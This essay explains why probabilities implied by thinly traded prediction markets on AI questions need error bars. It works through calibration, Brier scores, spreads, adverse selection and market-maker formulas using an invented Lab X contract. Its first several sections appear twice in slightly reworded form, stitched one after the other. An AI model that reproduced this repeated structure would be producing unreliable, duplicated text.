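# Error Bars on Market-Implied Probabilities for Thinly Traded AI Questions

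## Prices, probabilities and the kinds of error bar

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as who will win an election or whether an AI company will release a model by a certain date. Each contract pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price is a rough estimate of how likely traders think the event is. Journalists, researchers and forecasters quote these prices as probabilities. This is reasonable for a presidential election with many thousands of traders, but some markets on AI questions have a dozen traders and a few hundred dollars at stake, and their prices can be off by much more than a two-digit percentage suggests.

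Scientists show the uncertainty in a measurement with an error bar, a range printed beside the number. Putting one on a market price takes some care, because the price can serve as a measurement of several different things and some people who think hard about probability deny that a probability can have an error bar.

### Event contracts and the people who trade them

Neither the main US statute on event contract markets nor the regulations under it define "event contract". The federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has used the term since at least 2008 for contracts on the outcome of an event, typically with two possible payoffs, according to its *Prediction Markets* (2026). The simplest version pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and trades at a price in between. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction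 Markets* (2026) gives the standard reading, in which people take a $1 contract trading at $0.60 to mean a 60% chance. It applies that reading to "liquid markets", a condition people tend to omit when they quote the number.

Suppose a contract costs *q* and pays 1 if the event happens. A trader who puts the chance of the event at *p* expects to gain *p* − *q* by buying it. At 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents by buying, and someone who thinks it is 20% expects to make 10 cents by selling. Only a trader who believes exactly 30% has nothing to gain either way, a point that *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) sets out formally. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until the two sides balance, and the price at that point is the implied probability.

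How well a market price sums up the traders' opinions depends on the traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, built a model in which the price equals the traders' average belief, and found that the two are close under most other plausible assumptions. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists the conditions for the price to equal the event's probability: traders who are indifferent to risk and start from the same prior beliefs, competitive trading, no fees and enough money in the market. A thin market, meaning one with few traders, little money or few waiting orders, fails the last condition by definition.

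A price also reflects how long traders must wait to be paid. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) describes a contract on Polymarket, a large prediction market, about whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. The No side traded at around 96 cents for months. Few of those traders can have thought the chance of his return was 4%. Buyers of No wanted compensation for locking up 96 cents for months to earn four. The effect is smaller on a low-priced contract with a nearer date. If money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, six months of waiting would take a little under one cent off a 30-cent price.

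The four platforms that matter most here are Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. Traders use real money on Kalshi and Polymarket and play money on Manifold. Metaculus has no trading, and instead combines the probabilities its users enter. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis in which more than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the US midterm elections lost money.

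An invented contract, "Will Lab X release model Y by 30 June?", has six months left to run. The highest offer to buy (the bid) is 24 cents, the lowest offer to sell (the ask) is 36 cents, and the last trade was at 35 cents. Twelve people have traded a total of $2,000. For comparison, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts Kalshi's volume in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion, or $2,000 roughly every ninth of a second.

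Even the price of the Lab X contract is a matter of choice. *A Note on Prediction Markets* (Dawid and Mortera, 2018) describes a contract with offers at 57 and 59 cents and takes the midpoint, 58, as the consensus probability. With a two-cent gap, the choice of number makes little difference. For Lab X, the bid gives 24%, the last trade gives 35%, and the midpoint, the usual compromise, gives 30%. Traders who believe the probability is 27% or 33% have good reason not to trade, because buying costs 36 cents and selling brings in only 24.

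### Checking a probability against what happened

One event cannot prove a 30% forecast wrong. A long run of them can, and the basic test is calibration. A forecaster has good calibration if, among all the events to which they gave probability *p*, the share that happens approaches *p* as the number of events grows; that is the definition in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015). For contracts at 30 cents the arithmetic looks like this:

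- 12 of 40 resolve Yes: 12/40 = 30%, in line with the price.
- 6 of 40 resolve Yes: 6/40 = 15%, half what the price implied.

Calibration alone sets a low bar, since a forecaster who gives every question the same average figure can pass it. The Brier score, which *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) uses to compare forecasters, also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. For a forecast of 30%:

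- If the event does not happen: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09.
- If it happens: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

A forecaster who says 30% for events that happen 30% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Whether 0.21 is any good depends on the questions, and the skill score corrects for that. It is 1 minus the Brier score divided by the score from always forecasting the base rate, the overall share of Yes outcomes. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about real events, of which 29% resolved Yes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro forecast them with a Brier score of 0.134. From those figures:

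- Always forecasting 29% scores 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206.
- The skill score is 1 − 0.134/0.206 = 0.35.

A skill score of 0 means the forecasts did no better than the base rate, and a negative score means they did worse. This matters for rare events, where a Brier score can look good without showing any skill. If only 5% of questions resolve Yes, forecasting 5% every time gives a Brier score of 0.0475, which is better than 0.05.

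### What the interval is about

*Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) treats a market as a sensor whose price history is a noisy reading of the event. The comparison is useful because an instrument's error bar depends on what it is used to measure, and people use market prices to measure at least three things.

A **price interval** is the range in which the price would plausibly lie if the same market had more depth and less noise. Depth is how much money it takes to move the price by a given amount. For Lab X, the interval covers where the price might settle if a few hundred more people started trading tomorrow without any fresh news. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) defines a thin order book, the list of unfilled offers, as one in which a few trades can move the price substantially. The gap from 24 to 36 cents is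 a crude first indication of the interval's width.

A **belief interval** is the range of average trader belief compatible with the observed price. The reader takes the 30 cents as given and asks what the twelve people think. Groups with different average beliefs can produce the same price, because a rich or reckless trader moves it more than a poor or cautious one.

A **frequency interval** is the range for how often comparable contracts at this price resolve Yes. It is estimated from past questions and describes how events turn out more than what traders believe. For the 40 contracts above, 12 of which resolved Yes, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's formula) runs from about 18% to 45%. The interval is wide because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, each question yields a single yes or no, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. The interval also depends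 on the reference class, the set of past questions treated as comparable. Questions on AI releases might give quite a different frequency from all questions with under $5,000 of trading.

These intervals can move independently. Suppose a wealthy trader posts large standing offers to buy Lab X at 29 cents and sell it at 31. The price interval shrinks at once, because small trades no longer move the price. The frequency interval barely changes, because the offers don't correct a mistake that all the traders share, such as believing companies' announced launch dates. A long record of past AI questions would narrow the frequency interval, but the price would still bounce between 24 and 36 cents.

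Two other kinds of spread are often mistaken for error bars on a price. One is the uncertainty of the outcome. An event with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which at 30% is 0.21, the same as the Brier score above. The standard deviation is 0.46. Writing "30%, plus or minus 46 points" adds no information, because the 46 is calculated from the 30%. The figure is the same for Lab X and for a 30% candidate in an election market with a million traders, and more trading can't reduce it.

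The other is the range of future prices. Dawid and Mortera show that if each trader updates correctly on everything announced so far, the sequence of forecasts is a martingale, meaning that the best guess of tomorrow's forecast is today's. The price still moves, because the contract will be worth 0 or 1 on 30 June, so even a perfect forecast of 30% must eventually fall 30 points or rise 70. A price interval of 24% to 36% therefore doesn't guarantee that the price will stay inside it. A calm price chart doesn't mean the price is precise, either. Thin markets are prone to stale prices, which don't respond to public news that should move them, and a contract that nobody trades for three weeks has a range of zero over that period.

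### Does a probability need an error bar?

There is a respectable argument that putting an error bar on a probability makes no sense. The online essay *Ranges of Probabilities* presents it as a dispute between two forecasters. Alice gives a candidate a 36.5% chance of winning an election, and Bob says 30% to 43%. Alice replies that Bob's range reduces to its midpoint as soon as anyone offers a bet, and that there is no "true probability" for the range to enclose, because the candidate will either win or not. A contributor to the online discussion *Error margins* argues that someone half sure that the chance is 80% and half sure that it is 60% should just say 70%.

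The Lab X contract shows how strong this argument is. Suppose the release depends on a delayed shipment of chips. One reader thinks the chance of release is 50% if the chips have arrived and 10% if they have not, and considers the two cases equally likely. Another reader has never heard of the chips and thinks the chance is 30%. If a Yes contract is priced at 36 cents, the first reader's expected payoff from buying it is 0.5 × (50 − 36) + 0.5 × (10 − 36) = −6 cents, and the second's is 30 − 36 = −6 cents. Their expected payoffs match at every price, and for every spread of opinion with the same mean, because expected payoff is linear in the probability. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, makes the same point about a coin from a crooked gambler's basement, which a bettor with no idea which way it is biased must treat as fair.

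For a single bet at fixed odds, then, only the mean matters. I see no way around this conclusion, but the argument requires both conditions, and either one seldom holds for someone reading market prices.

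## Prices, probabilities and the kinds of error bar

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as who will win an election, what next month's inflation figure will be, or whether an AI company will release a model by a certain date. Each contract pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price is a rough estimate of how likely the traders think the event is. Journalists, researchers and forecasters quote these prices as probabilities, which is a reasonable shorthand for a presidential election with many thousands of traders. But some markets on AI questions have a dozen traders and a few hundred dollars at stake, and their prices can be off by much more than a reader would expect from a two-digit figure.

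Scientists show the uncertainty in a measurement with an error bar, a range printed beside the number. Putting one on a market price takes some care, because the price can be used to measure several different things and some people who study probability deny that a probability needs an error bar at all.

### Event contracts and the people who trade them

Traders in these markets buy and sell event contracts. Neither the main US statute on derivatives nor the regulations under it define the term. The federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has used it since at least 2008 for contracts on the outcome of an event, typically with two possible payoffs, according to its *Prediction Markets* (2026). The simplest version pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and its price lies between the two. Under the standard reading, given in the Congressional Research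 Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a $1 contract trading at $0.60 implies a 60% chance. The report applies that reading to "liquid markets", a condition people tend to omit when they quote the number.

Suppose a contract costs *q* and pays 1 if the event happens, and a trader puts the chance of the event at *p*. The trader expects to gain *p* − *q* by buying one contract. At 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents by buying, and someone who thinks it is 20% expects to make 10 cents by selling. Only a trader who believes the chance is exactly 30% expects no gain from buying or selling, as *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) sets out formally. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until the two sides balance. The price at that point, read as a chance, is the implied probability.

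How well the price sums up traders' opinions depends on the traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, built a model in which the price equals the average belief, and found that it is close to the average under most other plausible assumptions. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists the conditions under which the price equals the event's probability: traders who are indifferent to risk and have the same prior beliefs, competitive trading, no fees and enough money in the market. A thin market, meaning one with few traders, little money or few waiting orders, lacks enough money almost by definition.

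Prices also reflect the cost of tying up money until a contract resolves. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) describes a contract on the prediction market Polymarket about whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. The No side traded at around 96 cents for months, though few of those traders can have believed there was a 4% chance of that. Buyers of No had to lock up 96 cents for months to earn four, and they wanted compensation for the wait. The effect is smaller on a cheaper contract. If money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a six-month wait would lower a 30-cent price by a little under one cent.

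The best-known platforms differ in what their users have at stake. Users bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis in which more than half the Polymarket accounts that bet on the US midterm elections lost money. Manifold uses play money. Metaculus has no trading, so its users enter probabilities and the site combines them.

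Suppose an invented contract, "Will Lab X release model Y by 30 June?", has six months left to run. The highest waiting offer to buy (the bid) is 24 cents, the lowest waiting offer to sell (the ask) is 36 cents, and the last trade was at 35. Twelve people have traded a total of $2,000. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi's volume in the third quarter of 2026 was about $142 billion, an average of $2,000 roughly every ninth of a second.

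The probability implied by the Lab X contract depends on which price is used. Dawid and Mortera (2018), in *A Note on Prediction Markets*, describe a contract with offers at 57 and 59 cents and take the midpoint, 58, as the consensus probability. With a two-cent gap, the choice of price hardly matters. For Lab X, the bid gives 24%, the last trade 35%, and the midpoint, the usual compromise, 30%. A trader who believes 27% and one who believes 33% both have good reason not to trade, because buying costs 36 cents and selling brings in only 24.

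### Checking a probability against what happened

One event cannot prove a 30% forecast wrong. A long run of them can, and the basic test is calibration. A forecaster has good calibration if, among all the events to which they gave probability *p*, the share that happens approaches *p* as the number of events grows; that is the definition in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015). For contracts at 30 cents the arithmetic looks like this:

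- 12 of 40 resolve Yes: 12/40 = 30%, in line with the price.
- 6 of 40 resolve Yes: 6/40 = 15%, half what the price implied.

Calibration alone sets a low bar, since a forecaster who gives every question the same average figure can pass it. The Brier score, which *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) uses to compare forecasts, also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. For a forecast of 30%:

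- If the event does not happen: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09.
- If it happens: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

A forecaster who says 30% about events that happen 30% of the time averages a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Whether 0.21 is any good depends on the questions, and the skill score corrects for that. It is 1 minus the Brier score divided by the score from always forecasting the base rate, the overall share of Yes outcomes. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about real events, of which 29% resolved Yes, about the same share as on Metaculus. Google's Gemini 3 Pro forecast them with a Brier score of 0.134. From those figures:

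- Always forecasting 29% scores 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206.
- The skill score is 1 − 0.134/0.206 = 0.35.

A skill score of 0 means the forecasts were no better than always predicting the base rate, and a negative score means they were worse. This matters for rare events, where even forecasts with no skill can get a low Brier score. If only 5% of questions resolve Yes, predicting 5% every time scores 0.0475, which beats a seemingly excellent score of 0.05.

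### What the interval is about

*Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) treats a market as a sensor whose price history is a noisy reading of the event. The comparison is useful because an instrument's error bar depends on what it is measuring, and people use market prices to measure at least three things.

A *price interval* is the range in which the price would plausibly lie if the same market had more depth and less noise. Depth is how much money it takes to move the price by a given amount. For Lab X, the interval covers where the price would plausibly settle if a few hundred more people joined the market tomorrow and there was no fresh news. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) defines a thin order book, a short list of unfilled offers, as one in which a few trades can move the price substantially. The gap from 24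 to 36 cents is a crude first indication of the interval's width.

A *belief interval* is the range of average trader belief compatible with the observed price. In this example, it covers the average beliefs the twelve people could hold, given the price of 30 cents. Crowds with different average beliefs can produce the same price because richer or less cautious traders move it more.

A *frequency interval* is the range for how often comparable contracts at this price resolve Yes. It is estimated from past questions and describes outcomes more than traders' beliefs. If 12 of 40 contracts priced at 30 cents resolved Yes, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's formula) for the underlying frequency runs from about 18% to 45%. The interval is wide because, as Bosse and colleagues note, each question yields a single yes or no, so it takes many questions to separate a good 70% forecast from a poor 60%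 one. The interval also depends on the reference class, the set of past questions treated as comparable. Questions on AI releases might resolve Yes at quite a different rate from all questions with under $5,000 of trading.

These intervals can change independently. Suppose a wealthy trader posts large standing offers on Lab X at 29 and 31 cents. The price interval shrinks at once, because small trades no longer move the price. The frequency interval barely changes, because one person's money doesn't correct a mistake that all the traders share, such as a habit of believing companies' announced launch dates. A long record of past AI questions would narrow the frequency interval while the price went on bouncing between 24 and 36.

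People also mistake the uncertainty of the outcome for an error bar on the price. An event with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). At 30% this is 0.21, which is also the Brier score of a well-calibrated 30% forecast, and the standard deviation is 0.46. Writing "30%, plus or minus 46 points" would add no information, because the 46 is calculated from the 30%. The figure is the same for Lab X as for a 30% candidate in an election market with a million traders, and more trading can't reduce it.

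The range of future prices is another kind of error bar. Dawid and Mortera show that if each trader updates correctly on everything announced so far, the sequence of forecasts is a martingale, meaning that the best guess of tomorrow's forecast is today's. The price can still move. After 30 June the contract will be worth 0 or 1, so even a correct price of 30% must eventually fall 30 points or rise 70, and a price interval of 24% to 36% does not guarantee that the price will stay inside it. A steady price may also be imprecise. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* defines a stale price as one that stays put despite public news that should move it, and a contract that nobody trades for three weeks has a range of zero.

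### Does a probability need an error bar?

There is a respectable argument that putting error bars on a probability is confused. The online essay *Ranges of Probabilities* illustrates it with two forecasters. Alice gives a candidate a 36.5% chance of winning an election, and Bob says 30% to 43%. Alice replies that Bob's range reduces to its midpoint as soon as someone offers a bet, and that there is no "true probability" for the range to enclose, because the candidate will either win or not. A contributor to the online discussion *Error margins* argues that someone who is half sure the chance is 80% and half sure it is 60% should simply say 70%.

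The Lab X contract shows how strong this argument is. Suppose the release depends on a delayed shipment of chips. One reader thinks the chance of release is 50% if the chips have arrived and 10% if they have not, and considers both equally likely. Another has never heard of the chips and puts the chance at 30%. If each is offered a Yes contract at 36 cents, the first reader's expected profit is 0.5 × (50 − 36) + 0.5 × (10 − 36) = −6 cents, and the second's is 30 − 36 = −6 cents. The two match at every price, and for every spread of opinion with the same mean, because expected profit is linear in the chance. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, makes the same point about a coin from a crooked gambler's basement. A bettor who has no idea which way the coin is biased must treat it as fair.

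For a single bet at fixed odds, then, only the mean matters. The argument is sound, but it needs both conditions.

The spread of a probability estimate matters when a bet covers more than one event. In *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*, van Enk (2014) calculates that the chance of winning two bets on events of the same type is the square of the mean plus the variance. Suppose a rival, Lab Z, is waiting for the same chips and faces the same odds. A reader who gives each lab 30% and treats them as unrelated puts the chance that both release in time at 9%. A reader who knows about the chips puts it at 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 13%. Both readers give each lab 30%, but the second reader's figure for the pair is almost 50% higher. Bets on several events at once, which gamblers call parlays, accounted for about $68 billion of Kalshi's quarter, according to Gouker.

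Fixed odds are just as fragile. If a reader with a 30% estimate offers to buy or sell at 30 cents to anyone, a customer who knows whether the chips have arrived will buy when the chance is 50% and sell when it is 10%. The reader loses 20 cents on average either way. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* shows that over repeated bets, someone who knows the true frequency will almost surely bankrupt a forecaster who offers odds based on a wrong one.

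The reply that matters most for reading a market is that two people who give the same probability can respond differently to new evidence. In *Ranges of Probabilities*, one person has drawn 6 red balls out of 10 from an urn and another has drawn 60 out of 100. Both say 60% for the next draw, but one more red ball would shift the first person's estimate more. If the estimate is simply the proportion of red balls drawn, one more red ball raises it from 30% to 36% after 3 in 10, but only to 31% after 30 in 100. Pearl defines being unsure of a probability as holding a belief that further evidence could easily change, and *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) similarly treats a second-order probability as a willingness to revise the first-order one. News that the chips have arrived should raise the informed reader's probability from 30% to 50%.

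This sounds close to the range of future prices, but an example from Pearl shows the difference. In it, a hidden bell will ring if and only if a fair coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would move the estimate from 50% to 100%, and hearing nothing would move it to 0%. Yet nobody becomes less confident that the coin is fair on learning that the bell exists. Only evidence about the causes of the result counts, not evidence that merely reveals it. Lab X's launch announcement is like the bell because it reveals the result, while the chip shipment is like the coin's bias because it is one of the causes.

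Pearl's account uses only ordinary probabilities over the things that might turn out to matter, and a reader can put an interval around a market price in the same way. Some philosophers go further and represent belief itself as a set of probability functions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls a "credal committee".

An outsider should follow a price move more closely in a market with many traders than in one with few. Suppose one new buyer takes Lab X from 30 to 40 cents. In a market with thousands of active traders, a ten-cent rise that lasts means that many people have changed their minds or that a few have staked a great deal, so the outsider should follow most of it. With only twelve traders, it may reflect one person's hunch and a couple of hundred dollars, so the outsider should follow much less of it. By contrast, solid outside news, such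 as a supplier confirming the shipment, should move the outsider further from a 30% price set by twelve people than from one set by thousands, because the thousands have probably allowed for some of the news already.

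## How the displayed price is formed when few orders are waiting

Kalshi and Polymarket run order books, so customers set the prices of contracts by trading with each other. On a busy contract, they trade so often that how the platform chooses the number it displays hardly matters. On the Lab X contract, however, an order worth less than $4 can move the displayed number by eleven points.

### How orders meet

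A new contract has no price. In Polymarket's example of how the first price forms, one person offers 60 cents for a Yes contract and another offers 40 cents for a No contract. Their offers total $1, the amount the winner will collect, so the exchange takes the dollar and issues one contract of each kind. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* describes the same procedure using a product launch as the example, with Yes at 70 cents and No at 30 cents.

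Because one Yes and one No together always pay $1, an offer to buy No at 64 cents is also an offer to sell Yes at 36 cents. Kalshi relies on this in its data feed, which lists only offers to buy, so the Yes ask has to be calculated as $1 minus the highest No bid. For Lab X, the highest Yes bid is 24 cents and the highest No bid is 64 cents. The Yes ask is therefore 36 cents, and the spread, the gap between bid and ask, is 12 cents.

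Suppose these are the orders nearest the price on Lab X:

| Waiting order | Price | Contracts | Cost of taking all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell Yes | 50¢ | 400 | $200 |
| Sell Yes | 42¢ | 500 | $210 |
| Sell Yes | 36¢ | 250 | $90 |
| Buy Yes | 24¢ | 250 | $190 |
| Buy Yes | 20¢ | 250 | $200 |
| Buy Yes | 12¢ | 125 | $110 |

The lower three costs look high because a newcomer, who has no Yes contracts to sell, bets against the release by buying No, which costs 76 cents when the bid for Yes is 24 cents.

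A trader who wants to buy immediately pays the ask of 36 cents, while one willing to wait can post a bid at 28. If an order is larger than the quantity available at the best price, the rest fills at the next price. Someone buying 350 contracts, for example, gets 250 at 36 cents and 100 at 42, which leaves both the last trade price and the new ask at 42 cents.

Now suppose that nobody changes their mind about Lab X, but people keep arriving to trade a few contracts each, as likely to sell as to buy. Every buyer pays 36 cents and every seller receives 24 cents, so each trade is equally likely to repeat the previous price or move 12 cents from it. The last-trade price has a standard deviation of 6 cents, and a chart of it would look as if the market were reacting to news.

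### Which number the platform shows

The "price" of Lab X could mean the bid of 24 cents, the midpoint of 30, the last trade at 35 or the ask of 36. Polymarket displays the midpoint unless the spread is wider than 10 cents, in which case it displays the last trade. A market with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 shows 37%. Lab X has a spread of 12 cents, so it would show 35%.

Because the display switches at a 10-cent spread, a higher bid can lower the displayed probability. If someone bids 26 cents for five Lab X contracts, risking $1.30, the spread narrows to 10 cents and the display changes from 35% to 31%, the midpoint of 26 and 36. If the bidder cancels, it returns to 35%. If someone instead sells five contracts at the 24-cent bid, by buying five No contracts for $3.80, the display falls from 35% to 24%.

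There is a case for displaying the last trade instead of the midpoint when the spread is very wide, since the midpoint can then be a price that no trader has ever accepted. But this rule applies in the markets where trades are rarest, so the last trade is likely to be old.

Kalshi is less exact about how it sets the displayed price. Its *Forecast Graph* page describes the plotted forecast as "based on trades made", and its *Price Graph* page cautions that the percentages are not absolute probabilities. Neither page gives a rule for choosing between the last trade and the midpoint. The same thin question may show 35% on one platform and 30% on the other even when the order books are identical.

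People who download the data have to choose which price to use. Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books* documents separate requests for the midpoint, the spread and the last trade, with a sample contract whose midpoint is 8.5 cents and whose last trade was at 9. That half-cent difference is trivial, but for Lab X the choice makes a difference of five points.

### Why the bid and the ask stand apart

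Traders who post orders could close the gap by offering better prices, but they hold back because they might trade with someone who knows more. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) traces this idea to a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. In that model, competing dealers know that some customers are better informed, so they set a spread that makes up for their losses to those customers.

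The Lab X quotes can illustrate the model. Suppose a dealer puts the chance of release at 30% and expects one order in seven to come from an insider who knows the answer. Everyone else buys or sells at random. Out of 70 orders on contracts like this one:

- 21 are on contracts that will resolve Yes. Insiders place 3 of these, all to buy. The other 18 split into 9 to buy and 9 to sell.
- 49 are on contracts that will resolve No. Insiders place 7 of these, all to sell. The other 42 split into 21 to buy and 21 to sell.

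The dealer receives 33 orders to buy, and 12 of them, or 36%, are on contracts that will resolve Yes. Of the 37 orders to sell, 9, or 24%, are on such contracts. To break even, the dealer has to charge 36 cents and pay 24. Those are Lab X's quotes, even though the dealer's estimate stayed at 30% throughout. A wide spread can therefore come from fear of insiders as well as from disagreement or lack of interest.

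In this model a trade also gives the dealer information. After one buy order the dealer's estimate is 36%, so the dealer raises the quotes around it. In the earlier example of people trading at random, the same buy order at 36 cents gave no information. A reader who sees a single trade cannot tell which case applies.

Albert Kyle's model, also from 1985, explains how far orders move the price. An informed trader hides orders among those of uninformed traders, and a market maker, who sees only the net total, moves the price by an amount λ for each contract of net buying. In the simplest version, λ is the standard deviation of the contract's value divided by twice the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. When there are few uninformed traders, their orders vary less in total, so λ is larger and each order moves the price further.

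Dealers risk trading against people with inside information. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, describe a Kalshi contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. After a relative mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, fraternity members bought No, and the Yes price fell from roughly 70 cents to 30. An AI company's staff and suppliers, and journalists who cover it, could have similar information about a release date.

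Bartlett and O'Hara tested the theory on 41.6 million Kalshi trades. They found that orders move prices more in contracts about a single company or person, as a Lab X contract would be, than in contracts on broad quantities such as inflation or share indices. They also give a break-even rule for a dealer who holds contracts until they resolve. The half-spread, which is the distance from the fair price to the quote, must be at least the insiders' share of orders times the dealer's loss on each insider order. In the Lab X example, 3 of 33 buyers are insiders and the dealer loses 70 cents on each, measured from the fair price, so the half-spread must be at least 3/33 × 70 ≈ 6.4 cents.

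Half-spreads on Kalshi average about 3 cents. On a 50-cent contract, that covers dealers' losses to insiders only if insiders place no more than 6% of orders. Dealers still earn a profit, which Bartlett and O'Hara attribute to customers who overpay for Yes. In the single-name group, 60% of trades are purchases of Yes, while 31% of the markets resolve Yes. A narrow spread is therefore weak evidence that insiders are absent, since dealers may be covering their losses to insiders with profits from other customers' mistakes.

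### When a formula sets the price

Manifold needs no waiting orders. It uses an automated market maker, a formula that always offers a price and changes it with each trade. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, set out the simplest kind, the constant-product rule. The market maker holds a pool of *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, and the price of Yes is *n*/(*n* + *y*). A pool of 700 Yes and 300 No shares gives 300/1,000 = 30%. When someone spends 74 units on Yes:

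1. The market maker turns the 74 units into 74 Yes shares and 74 No shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 774 Yes and 374 No.
2. It gives the buyer enough Yes shares to bring the product of the two holdings back to 700 × 300 = 210,000. That leaves 210,000/374 = 561 Yes shares in the pool, so the buyer gets 213.
3. The new price is 374/(374 + 561) = 40%.

The buyer has paid an average of 35 cents a share and moved the price ten points. Any upward move costs √(*yn*) × (√*o*₁ − √*o*₀), where *o*₀ and *o*₁ are the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), before and after. For a downward move, the formula uses the odds against the event instead. Moving the price in the same pool from 30% down to 20% costs 217 units, almost three times as much as moving it up to 40%. At 30%, Yes shares cost less than No shares, so a given sum buys more of them and moves the price further.

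Manifold's version weights the two kinds of share differently. It keeps *y*^*w* × *n*^(1−*w*) constant, so a market can open at any probability with equal numbers of each. With *w* = 0.3 and 500 shares of each kind, the price starts at 30%, and moving it to 40% costs about 71 units.

Those units are play money. When Rasooly and Rozzi ran a field experiment on Manifold in 2023 and 2024, 100 units cost $1, so the 74-unit purchase would have cost 74 cents. Their sample of 817 markets, many about AI, excluded any in which a five-point move would have cost more than 200 units, or $2. The markets had 27 traders on average, and the effects of the researchers' bets were still visible 60 days later.

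The other well-known formula is the logarithmic rule, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 2003. If traders hold *q*_Y Yes shares and *q*_N No shares, the total they have paid in is, up to a constant, *C* = *b* × ln(e^(*q*_Y/*b*) + e^(*q*_N/*b*)), where the operator chooses *b*. The price of Yes is the rate at which *C* rises as traders buy more Yes, which equals e^(*q*_Y/*b*) / (e^(*q*_Y/*b*) + e^(*q*_N/*b*)).

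Two consequences are useful for thin markets. As Feil and Nendel (2026), in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, point out, the log-odds of the price, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are proportional to the net number of shares traders hold. Each Yes share adds 1/*b* to the log-odds, wherever the price stands. And the cost of pushing the price up from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is *b* × ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)). For the move from 30% to 40%:

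- The cost is *b* × ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154*b*.
- With *b* = 100, that is 15.4 units.
- With *b* = 481, it is 74 units, the same as in the constant-product pool.

The operator pays for this depth. In a market that opens at 50%, the operator can lose at most *b* × ln 2, or 0.693*b*, because *C* starts at that value and never falls below what the winners can collect. At *b* = 481, the maximum loss is 333 units. For the ten-point move to cost $500, the operator would need a *b* of about 3,240 and would risk about $2,250. How hard such a price is to move therefore depends on the operator's budget, and can be the same for a question nobody has studied as for one that experts follow closely.

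Prices set by a formula have no visible spread, because a very small order trades at almost exactly the displayed price. This makes them look more precise than they are. Feil and Nendel also point out that a formula's price doesn't change until somebody trades, whereas quotes in an order book can move before any trade because traders can cancel or change their offers when news arrives. One Manifold market quoted by a popular blog had almost no activity from 9 to 15 March 2026.

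### Spreads and depth on real contracts

The same blog post quoted a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would be worth $500 billion or more. The contract stood at about 90%, a number that received a lot of attention. In mid-March, $59 would have cleared enough waiting orders on one side to take it to 75%, or $370 counting the orders listed on the other side as well.

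In late February, people could bet on whether Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, would ban Claude by the end of March. A $1,000 trade would have moved the price on Polymarket by about 20 points. On Kalshi, the best bid and ask were about 40 cents apart, so the last-trade price could swing by 20 points or more depending on whether the latest customer had bought or sold.

These contracts differ greatly from the ones researchers usually measure. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) studied 600 Polymarket markets between February and April 2026. For contracts priced from 40 to 60 cents, the median spread was about 4% of the midpoint, or two cents on a 50-cent contract. For contracts below 10 cents, it was 13% to 18% of the midpoint, though still only about a cent. By comparison, the Lab X spread is 40% of its midpoint.

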